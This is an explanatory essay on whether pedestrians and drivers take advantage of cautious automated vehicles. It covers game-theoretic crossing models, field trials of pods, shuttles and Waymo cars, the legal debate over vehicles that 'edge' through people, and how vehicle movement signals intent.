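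The example leaves out another disadvantage of a robotaxi fleet, which is that its cars run much the same software. Anyone who steps in front of one and sees it stop has learned how the others are likely to respond, whereas a pedestrian meets thousands of different human drivers and learns little about any of them.

### The conditions

Millard-Ball's conclusion depends on pedestrians being able to tell which vehicles are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reported his point that, because automated cars would arrive gradually, people might not know whether a person or a computer was driving and would still wait to be sure the car had seen them.

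The example shows how strong this protection could be. Suppose that 99 of every 100 cars are automated and always stop, and that one human driver in a thousand fails to stop. If the cars all look alike, the chance that the next car won't stop is one in 100,000. That is still ten times the risk at which our pedestrian should wait. If she can tell the cars apart, she can safely step out in front of the 99 automated ones.

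Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, built a more detailed version of this game, in which a cyclist arrives at a zebra crossing and can tell whether the approaching vehicle is automated. In the mixed equilibrium, the cyclist always rides across in front of an automated vehicle but yields to a human driver about 94% of the time. The exact percentage means little because the researchers chose the costs themselves. They expected cyclists to recognise automated vehicles because these would probably look quite different from ordinary cars. Most robotaxis do look different, with conspicuous sensors and often a company logo.

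The vehicle also needs room to brake. On a dry road, a car that starts braking half a second after someone steps out needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 21 metres from 50 km/h. Someone who steps out 15 metres ahead is therefore safe at the lower speed but not at the higher one, however good the software is. Pedestrians would have the most power over automated vehicles on slow streets, such as the shared spaces in Auckland, but would still have to judge the gap on fast roads.

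The game also assumes that people care only about saving time and avoiding injury. The family who lined up against a wall in Sion presumably also wanted to be considerate. If most people think courtesy is worth a second or two, many will let a vehicle pass even when they know it would stop. Researchers would have to observe how many people do this, because game theory cannot predict it.

### Sequential Chicken

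Real encounters last several seconds, and each side can watch the other and change its decision. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) therefore models an encounter as a series of small games of chicken. In this model, called Sequential Chicken, two road users on crossing paths repeatedly choose to go slow or fast until one gives way or they collide.

The model divides each path into squares and time into turns. The vehicle is y squares from the point where the paths cross, and the pedestrian is x squares from it. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to go slow, which moves them one square closer, or fast, which moves them two. A player yields by going slow and never stops completely. Neither player can steer, and they can signal only through speed.

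Each position has a value, written v(y, x). This is the pair of results that the vehicle and the pedestrian can expect if both play as well as possible from there. The value of a position is the equilibrium value of this game, whose entries are the values of the four positions that could come next:

| v(y, x) = | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle slow** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
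| **Vehicle fast** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

The definition is recursive, with each value depending on later values, but the recursion always ends because both players move forward on every turn. If both are on the last two squares of their paths, numbered 0 and 1, at the same time, the model counts a collision and each receives the collision penalty. If one gets through first, the result depends only on how much time each has lost. A computer can work backwards from these endings to find the value of every other position.

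Suppose both players are three squares away, moments before a possible collision. If both go fast, they land on square 1 together and collide. If both go slow, they reach square 2 together, and then every possible move puts both of them on the last two squares. They avoid a collision only if one goes slow and the other fast. Neither knows which the other will choose, so the best each can do is choose fast or slow with roughly even odds.

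When the players are further away, each is very unlikely to yield on any one turn, because yielding early loses time and the other may still give way. The probability of yielding rises towards one half as they approach. As soon as one goes slow while the other goes fast, the contest is over, because the player now ahead will get through first. Both should go fast from then on.

The chance that neither the pedestrian nor the vehicle has yielded keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Fox and colleagues conclude that if position is the only way to signal intent, optimal play must include some chance of a collision. A pedestrian who knows that the vehicle occasionally won't give way has a reason to yield, as she does with the drunk driver in Millard-Ball's argument. In effect, the software would deliberately reproduce a little of the uncertainty that bad drivers create. If the pedestrian fears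 a collision enough, the vehicle needs to keep going only very rarely.

A collision hurts a pedestrian much more than a car, and the model does not handle this difference well. Camara and Fox report, plausibly, that the weaker player yields more often when the costs are unequal, but the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot example gives the opposite result. If a collision costs the pedestrian 100 seconds and the vehicle only 3, the pedestrian goes half the time and the vehicle goes once in 99 encounters. This happens because each side's probability of going has to leave the other side indifferent between going and yielding, so it depends on the other side's costs.

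Real pedestrians are unlikely to behave like this. Sequential Chicken uses its own rule for choosing among equilibria, which probably explains why its results look more sensible. But this means its predictions depend on that rule as well as on how much people fear being hit.

### The test with a real vehicle

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, April 2026) reports the first test of Sequential Chicken with people on foot and a real automated vehicle. The researchers limited the vehicle, a one-passenger OpenPodcar2, to 0.2 metres per second, much slower than a stroll.

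In one experiment, researchers asked 27 volunteers to cross in front of a vehicle 20 times each. The volunteers had to take small steps and put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to between a third and a quarter of normal walking speed. The researchers told them in printed instructions that the vehicle would behave like a human driver, sometimes letting them pass and sometimes trying to go first.

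A camera on the bonnet tracked the pedestrian. Every half second, the software estimated when the pedestrian and the vehicle would each reach the crossing point. If one was going to get there well ahead of the other, the vehicle drove on. If they were going to arrive together, the software chose full speed or half speed at random, using the model's probabilities. Soni and Fox set the collision cost for these calculations at 100 seconds.

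The team had to stop the vehicle's normal obstacle avoidance from detecting pedestrians, because it would have interfered with the game. A safety passenger held down a switch throughout and could cut the power at once by releasing it. The passenger made three emergency stops, and nobody was hurt. Each time, the participant admitted to deliberately testing whether the passenger would react, and said they would not have been so aggressive without that protection.

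The tracking system recorded 5,773 data points. In 572 of them, a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to arrive at the same time and had to settle who would go first. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of these conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. The pedestrian slowed immediately in 150 of the 572.

The experimenters' procedure partly produced the 57%, so it is not a clean measure of how assertive people are around automated vehicles. To create as many close contests as possible, the experimenters started the vehicle closer to the crossing point next time if a pedestrian won, and further away if a pedestrian lost. This pushes the result towards an even split, whatever people's natural habits are.

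Four metres from the crossing point, hardly any pedestrians had yielded. The proportion then rose in an S-shaped curve, and by the end almost everyone had yielded if the vehicle had not. The Sequential Chicken model predicts a curve of this shape, and it fitted best with a collision cost of 3 seconds. It fitted poorly in the last metre, where it predicts a nearly even chance of yielding, but nearly all the pedestrians who got that far yielded. Soni and Fox point out that few people got that far, so the error makes little difference to the overall curve.

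This is reasonable evidence that people yield more as they get closer, roughly as the model describes. Many other models would also predict that, and the researchers have published their data so that others can test those models.

The experiment does not show that the vehicle's small threat made people more willing to yield, because it had no comparison group facing a vehicle that always gave way. If the model is right, participants in such a group should learn within a few crossings that they never have to slow down. Twenty crossings each would be enough to observe this, so adding the group would be a natural next experiment.

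### Why only three seconds?

A collision cost of 3 seconds is far too low if it refers to being hit by a car. Soni and Fox would have expected something like millions of seconds.

Their preferred explanation is personal space. The model counts a collision whenever both players are at or next to the crossing point, so near misses are included. People dislike having a vehicle right beside them even if it does not touch them, and avoiding that discomfort might be worth 3 seconds to them. Camara and Fox developed the same idea from the work of the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into an intimate zone extending to 45 centimetres, a personal zone to 1.2 metres and a social zone to 3.6 metres.

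Camara and Fox derived similar zones from the physics of stopping. When a vehicle is very close, nobody can prevent a collision. When it is far away, the pedestrian can get clear on her own. In the region between, she can no longer get out of the way in time but the vehicle can still stop, so she has to trust it. For a vehicle moving at walking pace, the size of this region came within 4% of Hall's social zone. The match is striking, but it does not establish how many seconds discomfort in that zone is worth.

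A simpler explanation is that the participants knew they were safe. The vehicle was moving at 20 centimetres a second, someone on board was ready to stop it, and the researchers could not legally let it run anyone over. Soni and Fox accept that this may have affected the result. Being "hit" meant only a failed crossing, but each crossing took a minute or two, so avoiding a failure was probably still worth more than 3 seconds to anyone who expected to have to repeat it.

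Earlier experiments do not settle the matter. Camara and Fox describe one in which pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, and the collision cost was again around 3 seconds. Bumping into another person is harmless but unpleasant, so this fits both explanations. With a simulated car in virtual reality, the cost was close to infinite. Those participants were physically safer than anyone in the 2026 test, so knowing that one is safe cannot fully explain the results. A simulated car approaching at a realistic speed may look more alarming than a real one that is barely moving.

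Soni and Fox describe their study as the first real-world validation of the virtual reality results. The general pattern of behaviour supports this, but their penalty of 3 seconds is far from the near-infinite penalty found in virtual reality. Engineers also cannot use the result to set the value for a vehicle that travels at 30 km/h. To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary how close the vehicle comes while keeping the real danger at zero. If people still give up time to avoid the closer passes, personal space matters.

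### Whether a vehicle should threaten people

Camara and Fox suggest that automated vehicles deter people from refusing to give way by using a common, mild penalty, such as driving uncomfortably close to them, instead of a rare, terrible one. Nobody in this debate proposes programming robotaxis to hit pedestrians as a deterrent, even very rarely. Camara and Fox call deliberately provoked crashes undesirable and unethical, and note that a court might treat a death caused by such programming as premeditated.

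In the one-shot example, the milder the penalty, the more often the vehicle has to press ahead. If a pedestrian would give up 100 seconds to avoid the penalty, the vehicle needs to press ahead only once in 99 encounters. If the penalty is discomfort worth 3 seconds, it has to press ahead half the time. If the discomfort is worth less than 2 seconds, the threat fails, because the pedestrian is always better off going than waiting. A vehicle that relies on a mild threat therefore has to threaten many people, including many who were not trying to take advantage of anyone.

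In 2018, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, which advise the government on the law, asked the public whether it could ever be acceptable for an automated vehicle to "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who did not move might be injured. They noted that a human driver with right of way might edge forward through people who were crossing, but would not do so if the people were standing around a casualty in the road. Software might not distinguish between the two situations.

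About 60 of the 125 people and organisations that answered were strongly against and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions, according to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis. Several were shocked by the question. Fox was the strongest supporter and repeated the argument that a vehicle with no credible threat would make no progress. The developer Wayve thought edging would probably be necessary in most city centres. These numbers suggest how much resistance edging would meet, but they do not measure public opinion because respondents chose to take part.

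The best objection came from people concerned about disability. A threat works only on someone who notices it, understands it and can move. A blind pedestrian may not know that the vehicle is edging towards her, and a wheelchair user may not be able to move away quickly. The charity Deafblind UK said edging would be acceptable only if the sensors always stopped the vehicle before it touched anyone. Edging towards the wheelchair user and helpers who held up the car in Sydney would have had no effect until they noticed it, and would then have frightened them.

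It also matters who chooses how assertively the vehicle drives. Fox told the Law Commissions that a carmaker with an assertive, masculine brand had shown some interest in programming its vehicles to match. Pedestrians do not choose the brand of the car coming towards them, so it is hard to see why they should have to put up with driving behaviour chosen to suit that brand.

British law does not yet give a clear answer. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, an article by the law firm CMS, explains that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, and that the government consulted on ten draft principles until September 2026. Vehicles will have to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists interaction with other road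 users among the themes. Careful drivers do sometimes creep forward, so the standard may leave room for a vehicle that does the same. It seems much less likely to allow a vehicle programmed to hit people with a small probability, because it is hard to imagine a careful and competent driver planning to do that.

### Alternatives to a threat

Respondents to the Law Commissions suggested other ways to get a vehicle moving, such as sounding a warning or taking a route that avoids crowds. Many wanted it to hand control to a person on board, which would not work in a robotaxi because its passengers are not there to drive. One company suggested spraying water ahead of the vehicle, "for the sake of provoking debate". Camara and Fox also discuss this idea and cite reports that the Chinese province of Hubei has sprayed jaywalkers, but spraying pedestrians would probably not make them like robotaxis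 more.

Other respondents wanted to make it an offence to obstruct an automated vehicle. The Law Commissions had already pointed out that obstructing free passage along a highway is a crime in Britain, so a new offence would partly duplicate an existing one. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans opposed any law that stopped people from crossing where they wished. A group of rights-of-way managers added that most country roads have no pavement, so people there have to walk in the road.

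In their model, Michieli and Badia fined the cyclist 15 points for riding or walking across in front of a vehicle that had priority. The only equilibrium was then for the cyclist to wait and the vehicle to go. However, they also raised the value of waiting for a stopped vehicle from 3 points to 15, on the grounds that waiting was now correct. If it had stayed at 3, riding across would still have been worth 5 points after the fine, and the cyclist would have kept doing it whenever the vehicle was going to stop. They also assumed that the fine was certain, which would take a lot of surveillance on a real street. So the model gives little reason to think that a modest fine would be enough.

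A less drastic option is for the vehicle to creep forward but always stop before it touches anyone. In its response, Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished this from deliberately making contact, which it said was unlikely ever to be acceptable. Creeping forward signals that the vehicle is about to go, which may be enough for someone who is only undecided or being polite.

A vehicle that creeps forward will still stop for someone determined to go first, and people who meet robotaxis every day will learn this. Whether creeping forward keeps working then depends on why the participants in the 2026 test yielded. If people dislike having a vehicle close to them even when they know it will stop, creeping forward should still make some of them yield. If they yield only because they might get hurt, regular pedestrians will learn to ignore it.

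## Whether people take advantage of cautious vehicles

The argument that people will exploit cautious vehicles makes several predictions that researchers can check on the street:

- People will accept smaller gaps in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human driver.
- More pedestrians will cross in front of it instead of waiting or going behind.
- Some people will block it on purpose.
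- All of this will become more common as people learn how the vehicle behaves.

Each prediction needs to be compared with how pedestrians behave around human drivers, because most pedestrians at unmarked crossing points don't wait for human drivers either. Someone who walks out in front of a robotaxi might have done the same in front of an ordinary taxi.

Hulse connects these predictions to an older idea called risk compensation. Peltzman argued in 1975 that people can offset the intended benefits of safety measures by taking more risks in response. Wilde later extended the idea, proposing that each person has a preferred level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to return to it. If Wilde were right, pedestrians would step out in front of reliable vehicles until they were in about as much danger as before. Researchers dispute both theories, particularly Wilde's.

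### Pedestrians and pods in Greenwich

Hulse's London study tested these ideas with real vehicles. In early 2018, four electric pods ran along a path in Greenwich previously used only by pedestrians and cyclists. Each pod carried up to three passengers and a steward at about 15 km/h. The pods had the word "driverless" on their bodywork and reflective windows that hid the people inside, so it was clear what kind of vehicle they were.

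Before the trial, Hulse asked 267 people who lived or worked in the borough to rate the risk of becoming a road casualty. They thought pedestrians would be in about as much danger around automated vehicles as around human drivers, and that passengers would be in more danger in automated vehicles than in human-driven ones. So these respondents, who had not yet encountered a pod, did not generally believe that automated vehicles were safer for pedestrians, the belief that is supposed to make people bolder. But such ratings are an unreliable guide to behaviour, because women rated the risks higher than men did, yet Hulse found no significant difference in how men and women behaved on the path.

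Pedestrians seemed bold at first. Of 66 people who reached a crossing point as a pod approached, 48% crossed in front of it, 41% went behind it and only 11% waited. In the studies of human drivers that Hulse used for comparison, 35–40% of pedestrians waited. Just over half of those who crossed in front of the pod set off when it was 10 metres away or less. The pod covered 10 metres in about 2.4 seconds, slightly less time than an average adult needs to cross the lane.

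This boldness tended to fade as the pod got closer. The people who went behind it had also stepped out while it was approaching, but then curved round the back, and 30% of them slowed down. Of those who crossed in front, 19% sped up. These changes happened within the few seconds of a single crossing, so they do not show whether people became bolder or less bold over the five weeks of observation.

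People were much more likely to give way when they met a pod travelling along the path. Hulse observed 264 of these encounters. When the pod approached head-on, 95% of people moved aside, compared with 73% when it came from behind, though some of the others may not have heard its quiet motor. On days without pods, 54% of people walked in the middle of the path or spread out across it. When a pod was coming, people mostly moved to the open side by the river, which suggests that they wanted some distance from the pod.

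The study had no human-driven vehicle on the same path for comparison, and published figures from other places are a poor substitute. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians and automated truck convoys, lists many things that affect which gaps people accept, including luggage, waiting time, vehicle size, the number of lanes and the weather. On a path they were used to having to themselves, people might have stepped out just as readily in front of a slow human-driven van, and might also have moved aside for it. Still, the pods were slow, cautious and clearly labelled, which should have made them easiest to exploit, and nearly everyone who met one head-on got out of its way.

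### Testing, teasing and blocking

Hulse recorded one clear case of deliberate blocking among the 330 people observed. A young man noticed a pod behind him and stayed in front of it, so it stopped attempting to pass and followed him slowly. He eventually made an aggressive comment and gesture and let it through. Another man stopped a pod by nearly pressing his face against its window, but he seemed delighted to see it.

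Stewards on the Danish shuttles also reported that a young man in Aalborg crossed right in front of a shuttle, making it brake, then casually tied his shoelace on the other side. They also described a cyclist who rode directly into another shuttle's path and smiled when it stopped about 20 centimetres away. Some children told the researchers that they could tease the stewards by stepping in front of the shuttle, because they "know it will stop". Villadsen and colleagues concluded that such behaviour was the exception, and that most people avoided making the shuttle stop when there was room to go round it.

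Stewards are more likely to write down a near miss than a cyclist passing without trouble, so their logs cannot be used to estimate how often people took advantage of the shuttle. They also had to guess people's intentions, sometimes from a smile. But they knew the route well, and one observed that people wouldn't jump in front of a city bus, although it ought to stop too. If that is right, people were responding to the shuttle's automation and not just to the rule that vehicles must avoid hitting them.

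Video from other European trials is harder to interpret. According to Hulse, Madigan and colleagues found no evidence that people generally stopped or changed path to give priority to shuttles in France and Greece. However, their analysis combined people crossing the shuttle's path with people walking along it, two groups that behaved very differently in Greenwich. In a small German study by Löcken and colleagues, people left automated vehicles as much space as they would leave ordinary ones. Some stepped onto the grass to let the vehicle pass, and others refused to move when it came up behind them.

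Studies using cars with hidden drivers have found similar results. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), a study of 67 people, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues sent such a car towards pedestrians and cyclists at Stanford University. Pedestrians generally managed the encounter without difficulty, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. Pedestrians had the right of way there, so walking in front of the car was not taking advantage of it.

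Later hidden-driver studies did record misbehaviour. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) mentions "griefing", a video-game term for annoying someone on purpose, and pedestrians who played with the car to test its sensors. It also mentions people who felt less safe and chose to cross behind the car.

The game theory predicts that people will step out to save time, but in most of these incidents the people involved gained nothing. The man in Greenwich had to walk slowly to hold up the pod, and the one in Aalborg had time to tie his shoelace. They seem to have acted out of curiosity, amusement or hostility, and people who vandalise robotaxis in protest have different motives again. Curiosity should fade once driverless cars are ordinary, but the temptation to save a few seconds will remain. Counting all of this as "bullying" would therefore make future behaviour harder to predict.

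### Drivers who cut in front of Waymos

The best evidence on gap size comes from drivers changing lanes. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains recordings from Waymo's cars, which also track the vehicles around them. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) searched 25,906 of these recordings, each about nine seconds long, for human drivers who changed lanes and pulled in ahead of another vehicle. It found 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in front of a nearby human driver. It measured the gap as the distance between the merging car's rear bumper and the front bumper of the vehicle behind it.

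The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained when the researchers compared only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40–65 km/h. But the very smallest gaps were less common in front of a Waymo.

| Gap when the car merged | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
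|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 metres | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 metres or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo because they know it won't speed up to close the gap. Or they may have correctly judged that it brakes smoothly and reliably, so a smaller gap is no more dangerous. The recordings cannot show what a driver was thinking, and each explanation may be true of some drivers. The shortage of very small gaps fits the second explanation somewhat better, since a driver who expected the Waymo to always make room would have little reason to avoid a 4-metre gap.

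The cars' speeds also make the smaller gaps look less aggressive. The merging car was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo behind it, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins in front of human drivers. Because the merging car is in front, its extra speed widens the gap. A 7.58-metre gap that grows at 6.9 km/h reaches 9.5 metres after one second, which almost removes the difference. In 91.4% of the Waymo cases, the merging car was moving at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not closing when it merged. Alhuraish and colleagues instead treat the higher speed as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to accommodate them. (They once describe these speeds the other way round, but that would contradict their own median.)

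This is less reassuring because merging drivers do not always keep their speed up. In the one cut-in that the researchers replay in detail, the driver entered the lane 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo and then braked. The gap shrank to 5 metres, and at those speeds the cars would have collided 1.1 seconds later if the Waymo had not slowed down. The difference between the two groups is also larger when measured in time. At the median speeds, a Waymo would have needed about 0.6 seconds to cover the gap, and a human driver about a second.

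The difference could also partly reflect how the cars drive or how the researchers measured the gaps. Waymo's cars leave more room ahead of them than human drivers do, which may allow merges that would otherwise not happen. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from the merging drivers' intentions. To measure the gap between two other cars, a Waymo also has to estimate both cars' positions, and traffic may partly hide them. Errors in those estimates would produce more very small and very large gaps, which is the pattern in the human-driver column. The errors alone would not make the median gap in front of the Waymo smaller.

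For the Waymo cases, the paper also reports a median smallest distance between the cars of 12.1 metres during a cut-in, but a median gap of only 7.58 metres at the moment of merging. These can't both be bumper-to-bumper distances, so the researchers may have measured the first between the centres of the cars.

The recordings are also fairly old. Waymo's researchers described the dataset in 2021, before the company began driverless service in San Francisco in 2022. Many of the drivers who cut in there probably saw someone behind the Waymo's wheel, although its sensors would still have made the car recognisable.

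*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025), a second analysis of the same dataset, suggests the opposite. It sorted 7,636 lane changes into two groups by features such as duration, sideways speed and acceleration, and labelled the gentler group "cooperative" and the sharper group "defective". Based on the paper's counts, 38.6% of human drivers' lane changes in front of a Waymo were "defective", compared with 43.1% of those in front of another human. So drivers may have left less room for the Waymo but changed lanes slightly more gently. Chung and colleagues warn that the dataset contains inaccuracies, and they present their study more as a method than as a finding about drivers.

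Chung and colleagues also describe two earlier field tests. In one, by Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones. In the other, by Zhao and colleagues, drivers following an automated vehicle behaved differently only when they could recognise it as automated. This supports Millard-Ball's view that people must be able to tell which vehicles are automated before they can take advantage of them.

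### Learning from experience, and from other people

If people exploit automated vehicles because they trust them to stop, they should do so more as they see more vehicles stop. There is weak evidence from the Greenwich trial that perceptions can change. *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles* (Hulse, Xie and Galea, 2018) reports that 916 people surveyed before the trial rated automated vehicles as "somewhat low risk" on average, while 65 people who had ridden in or met a pod rated the pods as "extremely low risk". But these were different people, and 57 of the 65 were passengers, who were presumably already willing to trust a pod. Only seven had met one as pedestrians.

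The Danish trials are better evidence because stewards watched the same people over many months. Some regulars learned to step out in front of the shuttles, as the theory predicts, while others learned to give them more room to avoid a long wait. Road users have less reason to make room for a robotaxi that stops and restarts smoothly.

In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (2020), Liu, Du and colleagues surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea, who reported being more willing to bully automated vehicles than human drivers. Men and younger people reported more aggressive intentions. However, drivers may not act on what they say in a questionnaire, and these drivers may have had little experience of real automated vehicles.

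*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online experiment in which people played a simplified driving game, and some of them took the automated car's right of way. When the car's driving policy adapted to punish this, players did it again much less often. The experiment suggests that people will exploit a cautious vehicle when they risk nothing, and that they respond quickly once they are punished for it. It does not show how many would try it with a real car approaching.

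Other people on the street can encourage or discourage this behaviour. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), a review, describes studies with human drivers in which groups paid less attention to traffic than lone pedestrians and often accepted shorter gaps. People also copy one another, especially when the person they copy is breaking the law. One pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi against the signal could therefore lead several others to follow. But the review also cites evidence that larger groups exert some social control over their members. In Greenwich, people in groups were less likely than people alone to move aside for a pod, although group size made no measurable difference to how they crossed.

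*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, expresses hope that social disapproval will stop people from taking advantage of robotaxis, as it helped to end smoking in restaurants. The essay claims that people in San Francisco have already begun to police those who interfere with robotaxis. Its evidence for this is a television news video. Its main example of exploitation, a grinning man who crosses in front of a Waymo in Phoenix, is an imagined scene. Disapproval could still matter, since anyone who delays an occupied robotaxi also delays its passengers. But bystanders are more likely to object to someone who blocks a car for fun than to someone who crosses a second early, and crossing early would be much more common if the game theory is right.

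People can also learn that robotaxis do not always stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to yield to him in one week at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. One reporter's experience at one crosswalk cannot establish how often this happens, but people who have had a Waymo drive past them on a crosswalk have a good reason to check that the next one is stopping before they cross.

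### Which predictions hold, and where

The best evidence for the prediction of smaller gaps comes from drivers in American cities, who seem to pull in about 2 metres closer ahead of a Waymo than ahead of one another. It is not clear that these drivers are taking advantage of the car or even taking a greater risk. The evidence for pedestrians is much weaker. Fewer pedestrians waited in Greenwich than studies of human drivers would suggest, but nearly half of those who didn't wait went behind the pod. The comparison is also based on only 66 people and involves different streets.

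People do deliberately block automated vehicles, especially young people around slow shuttles, but this was rare in Greenwich and, according to the researchers, exceptional in Denmark. Blocking could plausibly become more common as people gain experience with the vehicles, and the Danish stewards' accounts give this some support. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of how often pedestrians block driverless robotaxis, although regular street users have had the most time to learn how those vehicles behave.

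Crash records are one way to test the stronger versions of risk compensation. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read incident reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Other vehicles also hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, whereas one would expect more of these collisions if drivers were routinely cutting in dangerously and forcing Waymos to brake hard.

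People may still be taking more risks around Waymo's cars, with the software braking in time to prevent crashes. That would be partial risk compensation, and it would delay passengers without appearing in any crash statistics. Wilde's theory that people take enough extra risk to cancel the whole safety benefit is very hard to reconcile with these figures, or with the much lower rate of pedestrian injuries that Waymo has reported since.

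## Communication through movement and gesture

People who step out in front of a robotaxi or pull into the lane ahead of it guess what it will do next mostly from how it moves. The robotaxi's software must likewise predict what they will do. Both the people and the software can be wrong, because a movement rarely has only one meaning.

### What a stop can mean

A car that brakes early is easier to understand than one that brakes late, even if both stop in the same place. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h and is 40 metres from the point where it will stop for a pedestrian. If it starts braking immediately and slows evenly, it will be doing about 29 km/h after two seconds, and she can see that it is giving way. If it brakes only in the last 15 metres, it will still be doing 40 km/h after two seconds, just like a car that isn't going to stop. The late-braking car stops about two seconds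 sooner, but she may have stepped back by then.

Where a car stops matters too. A car that stops several metres short leaves the pedestrian plenty of room, while one that stops with its bonnet over the line looks ready to go. Drivers creep forward from a standstill to ask for the next turn, or to take it. They also communicate through their position in the lane. The motoring journalist Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, gives the example of a driver who rides along the lane marking to show that they are about to force a merge.

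Movements and gestures have no fixed meaning. For example, a robotaxi might stop four metres short of a woman waiting to cross mid-block, with a delivery van stopped in the road just beyond her. The stop looks the same whether the robotaxi is letting her cross or can't get past the van. If the van is blocking it, the robotaxi may set off as soon as the van does.

When a robotaxi stops with a van in its way, a pedestrian may not be able to tell whether it is waiting for her or for the van. It is probably waiting for her if it began to slow before the van was in its way, or if it stays still after the van has gone. But she may not have seen it slow down, and if she waits for the van to leave, she loses time she could have used to cross. Robotaxis can clear this up only by moving or staying still, except for Waymo's cars, which also have a roof display.

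Drivers face the same difficulty at intersections. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Brown and colleagues on the "halting problem", in which automated vehicles sometimes fail to yield when they should and sometimes fail to go when someone yields to them.

The experiment that Broaddus and colleagues analysed suggests that people have the second difficulty as well. Fifty drivers in New York City wore virtual reality headsets and drove up to a simulated four-way intersection with yield signs. An automated car matched their speed so that it arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, one never did, and one imitated how people had driven in earlier sessions. The table, calculated from the paper's trial counts, gives the share of trials in which the human driver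 went first. It leaves out a scenario in which neither car clearly had the right of way.

| Automated car | Automated car had right of way | Human had right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 72% | 81% |
| Imitates human drivers | 45% | 69% |
| Never yields | 4% | 5% |

Right of way had a large effect on who went first only when the automated car drove like a person. When the car always or never yielded, its behaviour mostly determined who went first, whatever the rule. Yet even when the car always yielded and the human driver had the right of way, the driver let it go first in about one trial in five.

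Broaddus and colleagues also fitted a simple model that predicts how hard a driver accelerates or brakes from the positions of both cars over the previous few seconds. In the scenario with no clear right of way, the model captured a false start in the trials where the always-yielding car eventually went first. The human driver began to accelerate, then braked and waited before accelerating again. The drivers were young, with an average age of 27.5, and nobody could get hurt in the simulator, so the percentages probably don't carry over to real streets. But the experiment is decent evidence that a car that always gives way can still be hard to understand.

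### Which movements people prefer in a crowd

Unlike intersections, shopping malls and airport terminals have almost no traffic rules. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) therefore asked 116 people in the United States and Canada how an automated golf cart carrying passengers at up to 15 km/h should behave in these places. They showed each participant nine sketched scenes, asking about half the participants to imagine being a pedestrian and the rest to imagine riding in the cart.

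They drew five tentative norms from the answers:

- The cart should follow ordinary traffic rules when it passes or overtakes a crowd.
- It should keep its path separate from people's paths as far as possible.
- It should use lights and sounds to show what it intends to do.
- It should avoid collisions by changing speed, not by swerving.
- It should stop completely for a child who is running about.

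When the cart and a pedestrian approached each other at right angles, participants rated stopping or slowing down as much safer than steering round the pedestrian at the same speed. This makes sense because slowing down gives the pedestrian more time whatever she does next, while steering round her works only if she goes where the software predicts.

More surprisingly, people wanted the cart to follow road rules indoors. They generally thought it should keep to the left of a corridor when everyone was walking the same way, because faster vehicles overtake on the left in countries that drive on the right. Golchoubian and colleagues suggest that people had no experience of automated carts in malls, so they based their expectations on road traffic, the closest thing they knew.

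People's views on what should happen when the cart got stuck behind someone depended on whether they imagined being the pedestrian or a passenger. Most of those imagining themselves as the pedestrian said they would move aside, mainly because they disliked being followed, feared being hit or wanted to let a faster vehicle past. Only two said that the cart had the right of way. Most of those imagining themselves as passengers wanted the cart to stay behind, and 11 of them said it shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. The pedestrians' willingness to move therefore came largely from unease, which may also have motivated some of the people who pressed themselves against walls in Sion.

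People preferred that the cart follow the crowd instead of asking for a way through, but they also worried more about a cart approaching from behind than from any other direction. This is a problem for the cart's designers because a cart that follows the crowd is always behind someone. Keeping further back might help, but the survey didn't test different distances.

The survey's sketches, drawn from above, also cannot show how sharply a cart brakes or how long it hesitates. The researchers could not run trials with a real cart because of the pandemic, and they did not ask about a cart with a human driver. Their norms are a sensible list of manoeuvres to try, but the survey does not show whether a pedestrian who saw these manoeuvres would understand them.

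### How Waymo's cars became more assertive

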